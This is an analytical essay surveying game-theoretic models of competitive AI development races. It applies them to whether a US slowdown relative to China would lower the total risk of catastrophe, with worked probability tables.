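*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

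Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead in skill divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The leader then chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If it chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2). The leader's extra caution would therefore lead the second team to cut its safety and win, raising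 the risk of disaster to about 70%.

With an enmity of 0.4, a leader with the same lead could choose total safety. So a leader's caution lowers the risk up to a point that depends on the size of its lead and how much its rival hates losing.

The table shows the risk of disaster for a few combinations, calculated from the model's formulas. The higher the maximum skill, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

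| Teams | Enmity | Maximum skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and a smaller role for skill all make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters enough, adding teams can make the race safer because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

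Surprisingly, information can raise the risk. A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When everyone knows everyone's skill, two strong teams of similar skill both have a reason to cut corners, and one of them will win. But when enmity and maximum skill are both low, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own.

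The situation between the United States and China most closely matches the last column, because estimates of the American lead are public. When both sides can see that the lead is large, the leader has room to be careful, but a small lead puts pressure on both to be less careful.

### Luck, and laggards who gamble

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a better performance improves a country's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country can greatly improve its chances by being slightly less careful about safety. Recursive self-improvement would probably make the AI race more decisive, since a small lead could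 then grow.

Luck also changes the result about information. Unless the race is very decisive, countries that know each other's capabilities take fewer risks than countries that know only their own, mainly because a laggard competes less when it can see that it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the 1950s missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A false report of Chinese progress could similarly lead the United States to end an AI slowdown needlessly.

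In the model, a country's level of care also depends on its rival. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it cuts corners in response to its rival doing so. The assumption about autocracies is debatable, but a careful country could respond to any careless rival the same way.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two countries that learn as it goes on. In each round, a country can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker but safer version, or deploy the strongest version it has. The lagging country's behavior depends on enmity and on how good its technology already is.

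The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning with what it has. The leader can then afford to be careful, and the danger rises only if the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. The race is then more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that caught up could achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may also rush, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

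Chinese labs are only months behind, so they are probably capable enough to gamble. Whether they would depends more on how much Beijing fears losing. A government that mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals has less reason to gamble than one that expects the winner to dominate the world. American leaders who say the winner will dominate therefore make a slowdown riskier.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, both countries always deploy their strongest version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard can hold back. A small safety improvement that takes the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of a disaster, because the laggard now always deploys too. Larger improvements don't have this problem, so a slowdown should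 last long enough to make models much safer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played competing companies in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

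These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and both preregistered hypotheses failed. A setback in the game also harmed only the player who had taken the risks, unlike a loss of control over AI. Still, the laggard tended to play more safely when its opponent was careful and when the gap was shrinking, and a leader who slows down creates both conditions. If the laggard overtakes, the pressure of being behind shifts to the former leader.

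### What the newest models add

Most of the models from 2026 are about companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that race finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of compute they use for research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab adopts that limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

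Gan treats these figures as a scenario rather than a forecast, and they depend heavily on how much safety research achieves. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research achieved little, slowing down could increase the risk, because people would spend more months using dangerous models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the United States and China and offers the best formal support for the China objection. It tests two domestic rules: a ceiling on monthly risk, and a delay before a new model can help with AI research, which is much like Amodei's speed limit. Both rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the worldwide chance if the follower keeps racing. The worldwide increase comes from one set of assumed numbers, so it shows only that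 domestic pacing can backfire.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives more reason for hope. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put more into speed when more companies are racing. If one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary of the model by UChicago Harris (2026). A government's commitment is hard to make credible if the government can reverse it in a day, but an irreversible commitment would stop the United States from speeding up again when China got close. Outside inspections might help, since they would show that the slowdown was real and still let the United States end it.

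Models differ on whether fear of catastrophe alone would make countries stop. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies race if the risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and could do either in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new capabilities until deployment. Armstrong's result about information seems to conflict with this because Armstrong's teams choose only once. In a longer race, information also lets each side see whether the other is keeping to the slower pace.

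Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very high risk wouldn't stop the race. If a rival will deploy its AI anyway, and a failure would ruin everyone, waiting offers no protection. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect either side's decision, and both deploy too early. This assumes the rival will accelerate regardless. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can decide before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the benefit of being first.

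*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a simple version of that threshold. Suppose winning with a safe AI is worth *W*, a catastrophe is worth −*D*, and the winner causes one with probability *p*. If the rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). A country that thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good should therefore also stop if *p* is above 10%. If the rival keeps going, racing is still the better choice in this model, so the model supports an agreement more strongly than slowing down alone.

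### How much of the lead is worth giving up?

A simple calculation can combine the two effects of an American slowdown. Let *q* be the chance that the United States reaches the dangerous stage first, *r*U the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *r*C the risk if China does. The total risk is:

*q* × *r*U + (1 − *q*) × *r*C

Use 0 for the values without a slowdown and 1 for the values with one. If China's own risk stays the same, slowing down lowers the total when:

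*q*1(*r*C − *r*U1) > *q*0(*r*C − *r*U0)

Each side of this inequality is the chance that the United States gets there first, multiplied by how much safer that would be than China getting there first. A slowdown reduces that chance but increases that safety advantage.

Suppose, for illustration, that without a slowdown the United States has a 90% chance of being first and a 15% risk of catastrophe if it is, and that slowing down cuts that risk to 8%. If the risk is 20% when China is first, the slowdown lowers the overall risk as long as the US chance of being first stays above about 38%. If the risk is 40% when China is first, the US chance has to stay above about 70%.

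| Chance that the US is first | Total risk if China's risk is 20% | Total risk if China's risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, no slowdown | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| 80%, with slowdown | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| 60%, with slowdown | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| 40%, with slowdown | 15.2% | 27.2% |

The more careful the United States is than China, the less of its lead it can lose before slowing down makes catastrophe more likely. But even if a Chinese lead made catastrophe certain, this slowdown would reduce the risk if the American chance of being first stayed above about 83%. If China were as careful as the United States is without a slowdown, slowing down would reduce the risk however much of its lead the United States lost.

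The result also depends on how well American developers use the extra time. If the slowdown cut their risk only from 15% to 14%, the minimum chance would rise from 38% to 75% with the lower Chinese risk, and from 70% to about 87% with the higher one. Someone who thinks a few extra months would do little for alignment should therefore be much less willing to give up any of the lead.

Nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe would be under Chinese developers, because tests of current models don't show this. A halt of about three months would leave most of the American lead intact, so it probably wouldn't lower the US chance of being first from 90% to below 70%, but a halt of a year easily could.

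### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only catastrophes and leaves out who holds power afterwards, which many people who oppose slowing down care a lot about. To include it, let *v* be the harm from a Chinese lead that doesn't end in catastrophe, as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. China's risk in the formula then becomes *r*C + (1 − *r*C) × *v*.

If China's risk is 20%, setting *v* at 0.1 raises the minimum American chance from 38% to about 59%. A *v* of 0.25 raises the minimum to 70%, the same as if China's risk were 40%. So two people who agree about every danger of AI can still disagree about a slowdown if one thinks Chinese dominance would be much worse than the other does. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction might reasonably set *v* close to zero.

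Chinese developers might also become more or less careful in response to a US slowdown. In the case where China's risk is 40% and a slowdown cuts the American chance of being first to 60%, the slowdown raises the total risk from 17.5% to 20.8%. If Chinese developers felt less pressure and their risk fell to 30%, the total would be 16.8%, and the slowdown would help. If they saw an opportunity and took more chances, raising their risk to 50%, the total would be 24.8%. The models allow either response, and the difference is large enough to determine whether slowing down reduces the total risk.

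The calculation also assumes that the outcome depends only on whoever reaches the dangerous stage first, but several developers could reach it within months of each other. If both countries build dangerous systems and either could cause a catastrophe independently, it matters less who is first. With a Chinese risk of 20%, the American slowdown would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe from 32% to about 26%, whichever country is first. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that countries take less care when the work of the country that loses the race is also dangerous, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

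### Can racing be better than slowing down?

The main safety argument for racing is that the more careful developer should reach advanced AI first. The best reply is that racing makes that developer less careful, so the United States could win the race and still cause a catastrophe. Armstrong's model supports both arguments, because a developer needs a lead to be careful, but the lead reduces risk only if the developer gives up some of it to take precautions.

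Others want to race for reasons of power. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch call the competition an indefinite race, with no finish line, in which a country must always stay ahead. They argue that even a brief Chinese advantage could be dangerous, because Xi Jinping might act against Taiwan if he thought the advantage wouldn't last. They make an exception if safety concerns become "overwhelming".

An American lead can create the same pressure. If foreign governments believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, they might attack to prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether visible American restraint could make such a war less likely, and concludes that it deserves to be weighed against other options. Concern about war is therefore a reason to avoid sudden changes in who is ahead, but not clearly a reason to race, since an American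 sprint could cause such a change as easily as a long American halt.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Critics of racing argue that it undermines the conditions for winning safely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves researchers less time to study models at each level of ability. Racing also makes testing less useful, because a test that finds danger helps only if someone is willing to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

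Defenders of racing can reply that one country can't end these problems by itself. If China kept going, American researchers would gain extra time only until the lead ran out, and Chinese researchers might gain none. This is a good argument against a long, unconditional halt, but a weaker one against a slowdown that uses only part of the lead, because American researchers would gain that time whatever China did.

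Lawfare argues that the United States and China should race less if they are neck and neck. Both would be safer if they did. But in Armstrong's model, a country with no lead would lose the race by taking any precautions unless its rival took them too. A joint slowdown would therefore do the most good when the two are tied, and that is also when slowing down alone is hardest to justify. A country that wants to slow down alone has to do so while it is still ahead.

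*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what the United States would do after it won. If it reached AGI a year or two before China and then stood by, China would catch up, and there would be two such systems instead of one. The best answer is that the winner could use the time to improve its alignment methods, build defences and negotiate from strength. It might also get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, but that prospect might provoke a war. Improving alignment would mean slowing down later anyway, when models would be stronger than today's and the lead perhaps larger, but there would be less time to correct mistakes.
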